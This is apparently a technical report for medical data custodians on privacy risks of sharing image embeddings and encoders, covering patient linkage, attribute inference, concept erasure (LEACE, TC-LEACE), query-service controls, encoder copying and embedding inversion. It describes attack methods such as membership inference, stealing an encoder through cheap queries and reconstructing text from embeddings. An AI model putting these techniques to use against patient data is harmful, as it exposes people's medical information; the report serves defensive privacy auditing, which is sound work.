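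Other parts of the objection remain open. The study supports Engelmann and colleagues' doubt that foundation models are the cause, since 15 ordinary measurements did as well as most of the encoders. It has no baseline that compares the scans pixel by pixel, so simple image similarity could explain some matches. It also does not test an attacker whose scans come from a different study or scanner. The brain may keep its shape better than other organs, so success with brain MRI does not show that Nebbia and colleagues were right about retinas or chests.

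Evidence from retinal scans suggests that the scanner strongly affects whether embeddings can be linked to the same person. In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) used frozen encoders on cross-sectional retinal scans and trained a small classifier to judge whether two sets of features came from the same person. With RETFound, an encoder built for retinal images, the best match was correct 78% of the time on high-resolution scans. General-purpose encoders did only slightly worse. But performance was near chance when the scans being compared came from two different devices. An attacker whose clinic uses another machine might therefore learn almost nothing from embeddings that are easy to link within one hospital.

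Systems trained to recognise patients perform much better. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network that judged whether two chest X-rays show the same person with an AUROC of 0.994. When Vargas Quiros and colleagues kept only one photograph of each part of the eye per visit and device, the share of searches that ranked the correct eye first stayed at 99.7% in a Dutch cohort and fell from 98.3% to 97.6% in an American one. The images contain enough information to identify people across visits, but whether a general-purpose embedding keeps that information has to be tested for each encoder.

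In a March 2026 commentary in the same journal, a group led by Rui Santos was less worried about the danger. According to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, the group argued that predicting someone's age or sex does not identify them, and that linkage is unlikely "without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data". This is a reasonable description of most outsiders, but two hospitals that treat the same patients already have the auxiliary data. Revealing an attribute such as a past treatment can also cause harm even if the attacker never identifies anyone by matching scans.

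To test linkage on its own file, a custodian should allow matches only between different visits, and where possible between different machines. It should run the same attack on simple measurements and on shrunken copies of the images, to see what the embeddings add. It should also search for people who are not in the file, because a real attacker doesn't know whether the target is there, and a search for the most similar embedding returns a match either way. The brain MRI test did not cover this case, since every scan had a true match.

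The attacker therefore needs a threshold for accepting a match, and larger files produce more false matches. At a threshold that accepts 99.5% of true matches, Vargas Quiros and colleagues' encoder wrongly accepted a different person's eye 0.04% of the time in the Dutch cohort and 0.93% in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Searching a file of 10,000 eyes would produce about four false matches at the Dutch rate and 93 at the UK Biobank rate. Four candidates are few enough for an attacker to check against age, sex or visit date, so the custodian should include any other released information in the linkage test.

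## Removing a sensitive attribute before release

A custodian whose probes detect a sensitive attribute in embeddings can try to remove it before release. Whatever method the custodian uses, the recipient will still be able to infer something about the attribute from the label they are allowed to learn.

### Imputation

Guessing from the diagnosis alone whether a patient has a chest tube is imputation. The attacker knows some facts $v$ about a person and enough about the population to pick the most likely value of the missing fact, $\arg\max_t \Pr[t\mid v]$. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether published attribute inference attacks did better than imputation. These attacks also use a trained model, which has added nothing if they only do as well as imputation.

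One of their tests used a model trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict surgical procedures. The attacker knew everything in each patient's record except ethnicity and tried to pick out 100 Hispanic patients from 10,000 candidates, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were correct. Both attacks on the model also use imputation.

| Records the attacker could learn from | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
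|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| With black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| With white-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the attacker did about as well without the model as with it. Black-box access rarely helped by more than the margin of error. White-box access helped a lot when the attacker had few records, apparently because the model supplied information about the population that the attacker lacked. In a fair comparison, therefore, the attacker who imputes the attribute should have data on the same labelled people as the attacker who has the embeddings.

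The weak black-box results offer little reassurance to a custodian who shares embeddings. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, the attacker had to fill in each record's missing ethnicity before querying the model, whereas an encoder computes an embedding from the whole X-ray, including any tube visible in it.

### The imputation ceiling

For a yes-or-no task and a yes-or-no attribute, the best AUROC that imputation can achieve has a simple formula. He and colleagues apply it to the Dunedin X-rays, where pneumothorax is the permitted task and the chest tube is the sensitive attribute:

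| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 |

Let $\pi_1$ be the share of X-rays with a tube that show a pneumothorax, and $\pi_0$ the same share for X-rays without a tube. The association $\beta$ is the difference between them:

$$\beta=\pi_1-\pi_0=\frac{1253}{1423}-\frac{1943}{17814}\approx 0.881-0.109\approx 0.77$$

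An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can give every pneumothorax a score of 1 and every other X-ray a score of 0. A random X-ray with a tube then outranks a random one without a tube if only the first shows a pneumothorax. The two tie if both do or neither does, and ties count half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\pi_1(1-\pi_0)+\tfrac12\big[\pi_1\pi_0+(1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_0)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\approx 0.886$$

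This is the imputation ceiling. It depends on the size of $\beta$ and not its sign, because the attacker reverses the scores if the association is negative. An attack that beats the ceiling must be using information in the embedding other than the diagnosis. An attack below the ceiling may also be using such information, because an attacker who has only embeddings can be poor at inferring the diagnosis and still be good at detecting tubes.

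### Conditional leakage

Conditional leakage is whatever the embedding reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. To measure it, He and colleagues tell the attacker the true diagnosis, compute the attack's AUROC separately for each diagnosis, and combine the results:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{cond}}=\frac{\sum_d n_{d1}\,n_{d0}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_d}{\sum_d n_{d1}\,n_{d0}}$$

Here $d$ is the diagnosis, $n_{d1}$ is the number of X-rays with that diagnosis that show a tube, and $n_{d0}$ is the number with that diagnosis that do not. Imputation alone scores 0.5 because everyone being compared has the same diagnosis.

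The conditional AUROC weights each diagnosis by the number of pairs that the attack has to rank, so it can depend heavily on very few people. In the Dunedin data, about 2.70 million pairs come from X-rays without a pneumothorax and 2.43 million from X-rays with one. More than half of the weight therefore depends on the 170 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax. A custodian should report the AUROC for each diagnosis as well as the combined figure.

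### Some attribute always leaks

Ideally, an embedding would reveal the diagnosis and nothing else. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that this is impossible under a condition they consider realistic. Let $e$ be the embedding and $D$ the task label. Their least-privilege principle requires that, for every attribute $S$,

$$\frac{\text{best accuracy at guessing } S \text{ from } e \text{ and } D}{\text{best accuracy at guessing } S \text{ from } D \text{ alone}}\le 2^{\gamma}$$

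so a small $\gamma$ means that the embedding adds little to the label. They measure usefulness in the same way, as the factor by which the embedding improves accuracy on the task over always giving the most common answer. The theorem is that an embedding cannot satisfy the principle for a given $\gamma$ if its usefulness factor is greater than $2^\gamma$. Suppose an embedding raises accuracy on the task from 60% to 90%, a factor of 1.5. Then no limit below 1.5 can hold for every attribute.

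The proof assumes that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. A label therefore cannot rule out any X-ray, so knowing the label does not account for what the embedding reveals about which X-ray it came from. The assumption suits subjective labels, such as whether a face is attractive. It may suit a faint pneumothorax on which radiologists disagree, but it is harder to accept for an obviously collapsed lung. If the input determined the label, the custodian could satisfy the principle perfectly by releasing only the label.

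In the theorem, the sensitive attribute can be any function of the input, and the one that Stadler and colleagues construct comes close to identifying the individual image. The theorem does not show that an attribute a custodian might name, such as chest tubes, must leak, and hiding one such attribute remains possible in principle.

Their experiments are more worrying in practice because they involve ordinary attributes. They used face photographs and 12 attributes, such as smiling and pale skin. Whichever task they chose, the attacker's gain on some other attribute exceeded the embedding's usefulness. The researchers then trained each model to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute leaked less afterwards, but the gain on at least one attribute always still exceeded the embedding's usefulness, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. A custodian who removes information about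 chest tubes should therefore test again for pacemakers, rib fractures and anything else on the list.

### LEACE in two dimensions

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes one named attribute from existing embeddings without retraining the encoder. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that linear probes can do no better at predicting the attribute than if they ignored the embedding, if and only if the groups with and without the attribute have the same average embedding. A linear score's average over a group equals the score of the group's average embedding, so when the two average embeddings match, every linear score has the same average in both groups. LEACE makes the two averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by average squared distance.

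For example, ten X-rays might each have two numbers. The first is 1 for a collapsed lung and −1 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a tube and −1 otherwise.

| X-rays | How many | Original | Whitened | Projected | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, tube | 4 | (1, 1) | (0.79, 0.79) | (0.47, −0.16) | (0.4, 0) |
| Collapsed, no tube | 1 | (1, −1) | (1.58, −1.58) | (1.90, −0.63) | (1.6, 0) |
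| Not collapsed, tube | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1.58, 1.58) | (−1.90, 0.63) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Not collapsed, no tube | 4 | (−1, −1) | (−0.79, −0.79) | (−0.47, 0.16) | (−0.4, 0) |

1. **Whiten.** Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and their two numbers are uncorrelated.
2. **Project.** The whitened average is now (0.32, 0.95) with a tube and (−0.32, −0.95) without. Remove each embedding's component along the line between these averages.
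3. **Unwhiten.** Undo the rescaling.

The average is now zero for both groups. With a tube, for instance, it is $(4\times 0.4-1.6)/5=0$. Projecting without whitening first would also make the averages equal, but the mean squared change would be 1.53 instead of 1.36. In general,

$$r(e)=e-W^{+}PW(e-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding, $W$ whitens, $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening and $P$ picks out the component to remove.

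Removing a sensitive attribute can leave embeddings almost as useful for other tasks. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from embeddings of short biographies, which reduced linear gender probes to chance accuracy. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

LEACE guarantees protection only against linear probes, and only on the data the custodian used to fit it. In the earlier example, only the product of an embedding's two numbers separated the groups. If the four embeddings are equally common, the embeddings in each group average zero, so LEACE would change nothing and a small neural network could still tell the groups apart.

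### Why equal averages can expose the tube

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can still use a linear probe to tell from the erased embeddings in the table who had a tube. Among the collapsed lungs, the first number is 0.4 with a tube and 1.6 without, and among the others it is −1.6 with a tube and −0.4 without. The diagnosis has also become harder to predict, because the gap between the two most common kinds of X-ray has shrunk from 2 to 0.8 on the first number and vanished on the second. With realistic noise, a probe would confuse many X-rays of one kind with the other.

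Both problems arise because tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together. Setting the second number to zero would have hidden which X-rays show a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. But X-rays with a tube would still have averaged 0.6 on the first number, and the rest −0.6, since most patients with tubes have a collapsed lung. LEACE also has to cancel that difference, which it does by shifting the first number according to tube status.

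He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Suppose a linear score for the diagnosis averages $g_1$ for X-rays with a pneumothorax and $g_0$ for the rest, regardless of tubes. Then

$$\text{average with a tube}-\text{average without}=\beta\,(g_1-g_0)$$

LEACE forces the left side to zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average. Any linear score that is still useful must therefore depend on tube status within at least one diagnosis.

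A more powerful eraser with the same goal has the same problem. He and colleagues also show that if embeddings are completely independent of tube status across the whole file but still useful for the diagnosis, they must reveal something about tube status among records with the same diagnosis.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of across the file. The custodian calculates how the embedding varies with tube status among X-rays with a pneumothorax, and separately among those without. This gives two directions, which may coincide. TC-LEACE removes both:

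$$r_{\mathrm{TC}}(e)=e-W^{+}P_{C}W(e-\mu)$$

where $P_C$ picks out the components along the two directions after whitening. In the example, both directions point along the second number. Every collapsed lung becomes (1, 0.6) and every other lung (−1, −0.6), with or without a tube. The diagnosis is as clear as before, and an attacker can infer the tube only by imputation.

The custodian needs both labels to fit TC-LEACE, but can then apply the same transformation to every embedding, including unlabelled ones. Like LEACE, TC-LEACE can leave nonlinear patterns in place.

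### Results on chest X-rays

He and colleagues compared the erasers on embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on other hospitals' chest X-rays. They trained the attackers on erased embeddings of patients whose data had not been used to fit the eraser. In each round, they used validation data to choose between a linear attacker and a small neural network. All values are AUROCs.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
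|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker not told the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common audits, but its embeddings still reveal more about the sensitive attribute than the diagnosis does alone. The conditional AUROC is 0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797. In the first audit, a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees that result, so it is not evidence about new patients. In the second, the attack without the diagnosis scores 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, which seems to suggest that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. TC-LEACE has almost the same conditional leakage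 as LEACE. Its score in the first row is higher because it keeps the permitted association, so an auditor who looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that it leaks more.

TC-LEACE recovers about three-quarters of what the linear probe loses under LEACE. As the toy example would predict, LEACE did the most damage when the probe had to tell a pneumothorax with a tube from an X-ray with neither, where AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.614. Some of the original 0.949 probably came from using the tube as a shortcut, which doesn't help find untreated patients. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on X-rays without tubes (0.854 against 0.808), so it does more than restore the shortcut.

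These gains matter mainly to recipients who use linear models. A recipient with a small neural network loses little with either method (0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE). TC-LEACE also offers no more privacy than LEACE here. With either method, the conditional AUROC drops by only about 0.1, and a random patient with a tube still ranks above a random patient with the same diagnosis and no tube about 77% of the time.

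With two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, TC-LEACE's conditional AUROC was 0.025 and 0.023 higher than LEACE's. He and colleagues call these increases detectable but note that they are below 0.0785, a margin they set from the noise in the attack. They describe it as a detection margin, not as a tolerable amount of extra leakage. The margin is wide, at more than a quarter of the leakage that remained after LEACE in the main test.

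A follow-up analysis suggests an easy improvement, which is to fit the eraser on the embeddings being released instead of on other patients' embeddings. A custodian could do this if it had labels for the whole file. With the eraser fitted this way, a neural-network attacker's conditional AUROC with RAD-DINO was 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. The analysis was exploratory and did not measure how useful the embeddings remained, so the custodian would have to check that separately.

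Orthogonalisation, another defence, made the leak worse, raising the neural-network attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. It estimates the attribute's average effect on the embeddings and subtracts that effect from each one according to the patient's actual status. In these data, the estimated effect of a tube includes much of the typical difference between a collapsed lung and a healthy one, so subtracting it pushes apart the embeddings of two patients with the same diagnosis if only one had a tube.

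All of this evidence concerns one attribute and one task at one hospital. The group without a pneumothorax has only 34 tubes in each test set, and TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such tubes. He et al. acknowledge that their error margins do not include variation from retraining the probes and attackers.

### Results on photographs of faces

He and colleagues repeated the test on the 202,599 photographs in CelebA to see how the results depend on the association between the task and the sensitive attribute. They used four encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, with one of each pair as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute. The association between the paired attributes ranged from 0 to 0.684.

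LEACE offered almost no protection against neural networks. Conditional AUROCs after erasure were between 0.860 and 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original above-chance leakage remained, compared with about 73% on the X-rays. This may be because the attackers had about eight times as many labelled images as in the X-ray tests. If so, the X-ray results understate how well a recipient with more labelled patients could infer the attribute.

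Before running the tests, the researchers predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear probe's loss on comparisons between people with and without the sensitive attribute, averaged over all 85 pairs. The loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007, depending on the encoder, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for twelve tests. Most pairs were only weakly associated, so LEACE had caused little loss to begin with. TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs, but did very slightly worse than LEACE in the least associated third. These results are a reason to reserve TC-LEACE for strong associations, where the theory also predicts a benefit.

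The face data also supported a formula for estimating LEACE's cost in advance. Let $A$ be the linear probe's AUROC for the task among people with the same attribute status. For a positive association, the AUROC for telling people with both the task label and the attribute from people with neither will fall to roughly

$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This simple version assumes that $A$ is the same with and without the attribute. For the X-rays, $A=0.886$ among patients without tubes and $\beta=0.77$ give 0.61, close to the measured 0.614. The match is partly luck, because $A$ itself fell to 0.808 after erasure, and the formula assumes it stays the same. A fuller version that allows $A$ to differ between the groups overestimated the part of the X-ray loss it was meant to predict, at 0.146 against 0.128.

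### Adversarial training and nonlinear erasers

Adversarial training is meant to stop nonlinear attackers too. A second network is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the embedding, and the encoder is trained to make that network fail while keeping the embedding useful for the task. Stadler and colleagues used a version of this, gradient reversal, in the experiments where hiding one attribute left another exposed.

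The main weakness of adversarial training is that the encoder is trained against one particular attacker model, and a recipient can train a different one afterwards. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared earlier methods, including adversarial training, on language-model embeddings adapted to the task. Even after the best of these methods was applied, nonlinear attackers were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than guessing the majority class. Adversarial training can also be unstable, and it often requires retraining the encoder, which may not be practical for a custodian using someone else's encoder.

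Newer methods modify existing embeddings and penalise any statistical dependence on the attribute, linear or not. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, does this in many small steps and brought attackers' accuracy close to that of always guessing the majority class. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a decoder that has to reconstruct the original embedding from the erased one and the true attribute. Because the decoder is given the attribute, the erased embedding only has to retain everything else. On the biographies, with attackers guessing gender correctly about 56% of the time, roughly chance level, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator.

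Simai and colleagues prove that their method is safe against any attacker if reconstruction is perfect and the erased embedding is independent of the attribute, but training on real data guarantees neither condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the embedding is unrelated to the attribute, which is false when the diagnosis and the tube have an association of 0.77. In a related test, Akbari and colleagues increased the association between the task and the attribute in the data they used for erasure. They found that the stronger the association was, the more task accuracy fell when they hid the attribute.

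Both methods also aim for independence across the whole file, so they face the conflict that He and colleagues proved. One remedy would be to apply the penalty separately within each diagnosis, but neither paper tests this. For patients without a pneumothorax, 170 X-rays with tubes may be too few to learn a nonlinear eraser.

### A procedure for the custodian

1. **Count the combinations.** For each sensitive attribute, count the people with each combination of attribute and task label, and calculate the imputation ceiling. If that much inference is already unacceptable, no eraser will solve the problem, and the custodian should withhold the file or authorise a different task.
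2. **Attack the original embeddings.** Run the probing procedure from the previous section within each task group, with both a linear probe and a neural network. This shows whether there is any conditional leakage to remove.
3. **Choose an eraser.** LEACE is enough for a linear guarantee across the file if the association is close to zero. For a strong association, use TC-LEACE. The formula above gives a rough idea of what LEACE would cost recipients who use linear models.
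4. **Fit it.** Use the released embeddings themselves where their labels are available. He and colleagues required at least 50 people in every combination of task label and attribute, but their results suggest that even 100 is too few for an embedding of 768 numbers. Pooling data from several hospitals could help with rare combinations.
5. **Attack the erased embeddings.** Train new attackers on erased embeddings, give them the task label, and test them on people whom they have not seen. Report the AUROC for each task group alongside the ceiling. Then repeat the test for the other attributes on the list, and for linkage.

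If a neural network can still recover the attribute at the last step, more linear erasure is unlikely to help. The custodian can try a nonlinear eraser and test it the same way, against several kinds of attacker that were not used to fit it.

Another option is to share less. A recipient who needs only the diagnosis can receive a radiologist's yes or no instead of an embedding. A model's diagnostic score is less safe to share. On the original X-ray embeddings, the linear probe's pneumothorax score ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.909. This is above the imputation ceiling, so the score alone revealed more about past treatment than the diagnosis did.

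If recipients need full embeddings and no erasure method stops a neural network from predicting the attribute, the custodian should assume that recipients can infer it, and rely on limits on who receives the file and what they may do with it.

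## Restricting access to the encoder and embeddings

If a sensitive attribute survives erasure, or a membership test succeeds, the custodian can still limit what each recipient can see and do. These limits reduce what an attacker can use but leave the information in the weights and embeddings, so anyone who bypasses them can run the full attack.

### Five levels of access

The arrangements below run from most to least exposed.

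| Arrangement | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Nothing | White-box access; unlimited, unlogged queries | Computing to run the encoder |
| Weights under contract | Anonymity | White-box access; unlimited, unlogged queries | Legal work, delay, limits on use |
| Query service returning embeddings | Weights, gradients and feature maps; unlogged queries | Embeddings of any input it chooses | Sending its own records to the custodian |
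| Query service returning task scores | Embeddings | Scores for any input it chooses | The same, and only the tasks on offer |
| Analysis in the custodian's secure environment | Private copies; free use of its own data | Whatever staff load into the environment | Slower work, and checks on everything that leaves |

Custodians reduce exposure most by answering queries instead of sharing weights, because they can later close the service, whereas they cannot recall weights they have released. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that anyone who downloads the weights can repeatedly probe, modify and redistribute them outside the original sharing arrangement.

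This order holds for the people whose data trained the encoder. It partly reverses for the recipient's own patients, since a query service requires the recipient to upload the patients' scans, while public weights let the recipient keep those scans in-house. A file of embeddings doesn't fit the order, because it allows no queries but exposes everyone whose record is in it.

### Controls on a query service

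**Query limits** do little to stop membership attacks on single records. An attacker allowed 1,000 queries a day could test 100 images with EncoderMI, which needs ten altered copies of each, or 1,000 images with the embedding-length attack, which needs one query per image. Limits should do more against attacks that pool thousands of heart-trace windows per person, but perhaps not much more. In the earlier calculation with slightly correlated windows, cutting the number of windows from 2,000 to 100 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.06.

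A tight limit on queries can also stop someone from copying the encoder. In *StolenEncoder* (2022), the attacker sends images to a service and trains a new encoder to return the same embeddings. The researchers copied a commercial encoder with 5,000 queries, which cost $16. In all four tasks, classifiers built on the copy were at least 95% as accurate as those built on the original. A copy would help with linkage, and the provider could not log its use. It may not help with membership inference, because the attacker trains it on other images and it may not reproduce whatever is unusual about the original's response to its own training records.

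**Rounding and truncation** can hurt honest users more than attackers. When the service rounded each number in the embedding to one decimal, accuracy on a traffic-sign task fell from 75.0% to 66.3% with the original encoder, but was 75.1% with an attacker's copy. When the service returned only the 50 largest of 512 numbers, accuracy was 67.9% with the original and 72.7% with the copy. The copy does better because it returns complete, unrounded embeddings.

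*StolenEncoder* does not measure membership inference, but arithmetic suggests that mild rounding would barely affect EncoderMI. For an embedding of 512 numbers scaled to length 1, rounding to two decimals adds a squared error of about $512\times 0.01^2/12\approx 0.004$, which lowers every cosine similarity by about 0.4%. A member's average similarity of 0.97 becomes 0.966 and a non-member's 0.93 becomes 0.926, so the gap remains. Rounding to one decimal would turn most of the numbers into zeros and ruin the embedding for everyone. Truncation keeps the largest numbers, which account for most of an embedding's length, so the length attack would probably survive it. Rescaling embeddings to length 1 is a better defence against that attack.

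**Logging** lets the custodian look for suspicious query patterns, but these differ between attacks. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) defends against copying by penalising users whose queries cover much more of the embedding space than an honest user's would. It assumes that each honest user works on one kind of task, so their embeddings occupy only a small part of the space. Ten altered copies of one X-ray produce embeddings that are close together, so a membership attacker who submits them would look even less suspicious to B4B than an ordinary user.

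To catch EncoderMI, the service would have to look for near-duplicate queries instead, but an attacker can spread the copies over several days or accounts, or mix them with ordinary scans. Honest users also send near-duplicates, such as heart-trace windows that overlap by half. An untested alternative is to return the first copy's embedding for all the others, which would make every similarity between copies equal 1 for both members and non-members. Neither defence would stop the length attack, which never repeats a query.

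**Authentication** keeps out unauthorised users and ties each query to an organisation, which makes query limits and logs meaningful. It does not disrupt any membership signal, so a partner with a valid account can still run every attack that the service's outputs allow.

### When a score reveals more than an embedding

Returning only task scores removes the similarities, lengths and raw embeddings that most membership attacks use. Liu and Qu's attacks on classifiers built on an encoder performed close to guessing, which seems to support this approach, but *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a stronger attack.

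The researchers trained 128 shadow models, about half of them with the target photograph, and gave each a new final layer for a different task. They then trained a small classifier on the scores the models gave the photograph under every label. Evidence that the photograph was used in training can appear under labels that seem irrelevant. Training on a photograph of a dugong, a sea mammal, made the adapted models more confident that it showed an elephant or a platypus, although "dugong" was not one of their labels.

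At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 16.1% of the members of one training set, compared with 22.9% for an attacker who could query the original model directly. For a larger model trained on different photographs, the figures were 41.5% and 60.1%. Using only scores, the attack therefore found more than half as many members as direct access did. The attack found far fewer members when the new task was unlike the old one. When the researchers retrained the whole network to recognise pet breeds, it found only 2.6% of members.

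These models were trained on labels, unlike Liu and Qu's encoders, and this may explain part of the difference in results. Few attackers could train 128 shadow models of a large medical encoder. But a joint-training partner that knows some members of the training set might be able to train a classifier directly on the real service's scores, without shadow models.

The custodian can reduce this risk by returning fewer scores. A simpler attack that used only the top label's score found 3.1% of members instead of 16.1%, though the simpler method may account for some of that drop.

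A single number can reveal more about membership than an embedding, as one encoder's reconstruction error did in the heart-trace audit. The error measures how well the model predicts the original signal, which is what training improves for members, while an embedding is only an intermediate step in that prediction. The custodian should therefore test the exact output it plans to return by attacking it, and not assume that a shorter output is safer. A service that checks recording quality could return "usable" or "repeat" instead of the error. An attacker could still alter a recording little by little until the answer changed, but that takes many queries, so a query limit would help.

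### Are embeddings safe if the encoder stays private?

An attacker who has the embeddings can infer an attribute without the encoder whenever they know that attribute for some people in the file, as the participating site does in the chest X-ray case. They can train a probe on those people's embeddings and apply it to the others. Multiplying every embedding by the same secret rotation wouldn't prevent this, because it leaves all distances unchanged and a probe trained on the rotated embeddings works just as well.

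Keeping the weights private also achieves little if anyone can buy queries. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to recover short texts from their embeddings. They trained one network to guess the text and another to correct the guess repeatedly by embedding it and comparing the result with the target. Ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces, they exactly recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related instructions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose weights are private, and 14.8% with GTR, whose weights are public. The instructions were 60 to 80 characters long and often followed stock patterns, such as questions about symptoms, so the rate for clinical notes could be much lower.

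The hardest case for an attacker is an encoder that outsiders can neither identify nor query. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that translates embeddings from an unknown text encoder into those of a known one. It doesn't need any text that has been embedded by both encoders, but relies on the conjecture that different encoders arrange the same meanings in roughly the same shape.

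Let $u$ be an embedding from the unknown encoder and $v$ one from the known encoder. Small networks $A_1$ and $A_2$ carry them into a common space, a shared network $T$ processes them there, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ carry them back out. The two translations are

$$F_1(u)=B_2(T(A_1(u))),\qquad F_2(v)=B_1(T(A_2(v)))$$

Training adjusts all five networks to meet four conditions:

- Another network, trained as a detector, cannot tell translated embeddings from real ones.
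- An embedding that goes into the common space and back to its own encoder's space is unchanged.
- Translating there and back returns the original, so $F_2(F_1(u))\approx u$.
- Translation preserves similarities, so $F_1(u_i)\cdot F_1(u_j)\approx u_i\cdot u_j$.

The attacker can check all of these conditions without matched pairs. The conditions depend on one another. In one test with about 8,000 possible targets, 91% of the embeddings that vec2vec translated were closest to the correct target. This fell to zero when the researchers dropped either of the last two conditions.

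To infer attributes, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of 8,192 patient records and compared each with the known encoder's embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. They counted an inference as successful if at least one of the ten closest descriptions applied to the patient. Three of their five main encoders were built on BERT, and the table lists pairs of encoders that share this base model separately.

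| Unknown and known encoders | Translated | Not translated | Attacker has the right encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base models | 9–36% | 3–20% | 76–100% |
| Same base model | 36–90% | 40–98% | 96–100% |

Translation usually helped when the base models differed, but the results were still far worse than with the correct encoder. In all six pairs with the same base model, the attack did better without translation. If a custodian adapts a public model and keeps the adapted version private, an attacker may therefore still be able to use a related public encoder on the released embeddings without translating them.

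The success rates are hard to interpret because the study has no imputation baseline. If many of the patients had several common conditions, an attacker who ignored the embeddings and always named the ten most common diseases might do better than 36%. The comparison with untranslated embeddings shows that translation recovers some medical meaning, but it doesn't show that an attacker could learn much about a particular patient this way.

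The attacker also had an unrealistic advantage. Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million embeddings of encyclopedia text and search questions from the "unknown" encoder, then applied it to patient records, but a hospital's private encoder would normally have produced only embeddings of hospital records. Even so, when the two encoders had different base models, the share of translations closest to the correct target fell from 82–100% on ordinary text to 1–60% on patient records.

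Vec2vec also needs a lot of data. For one pair of encoders, 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder gave 81% correct matches, while 10,000 gave 1%. Training can fail, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, has since greatly reduced the computation the method needs. Dar groups each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the two encoders by comparing the similarities within each set. Suppose one encoder's heart and kidney clusters have a similarity of 0.8, heart and skin 0.1, and kidney and skin 0.3. Three clusters with nearly the same similarities in the other space can then be identified as heart, kidney and skin. The method repeats this matching 30 times, then fits a rotation between the two spaces and refines it.

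On the same five encoders, Dar matched 96% to 100% of embeddings correctly, using about 26,000 from each encoder. This took under ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. The result is strong evidence that embeddings from different encoders can be aligned, but Dar did not test patient records or attribute inference. Both sets of embeddings also came from one collection of questions, whereas an attacker would have to align a hospital's notes with public text that seemed similar.

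The idea may extend beyond text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations found without paired data can translate embeddings of brain scans between people who looked at natural images. Neither this study nor the text studies show that an attacker could align two hospitals' X-ray encoders. Still, a custodian should test attribute inference and linkage as if the recipient had the encoder, because the encoder may not stay secret and attackers with labels don't need it.

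### Secure research environments

A secure research environment, called a trusted research environment in Britain, lets approved researchers analyse confidential data on the custodian's computers. They can still train a probe to detect chest tubes if the environment contains the labels, and they can remember what they learn. But they cannot copy the embeddings out unnoticed or combine them with their own hospital's records, and staff check results before releasing them.

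Staff at trusted research environments (TREs) have long experience of checking tables and statistics for problems such as cells that describe only one or two people, but a trained model has no such cells. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that existing guidelines did not deal satisfactorily with requests to take models out of TREs.

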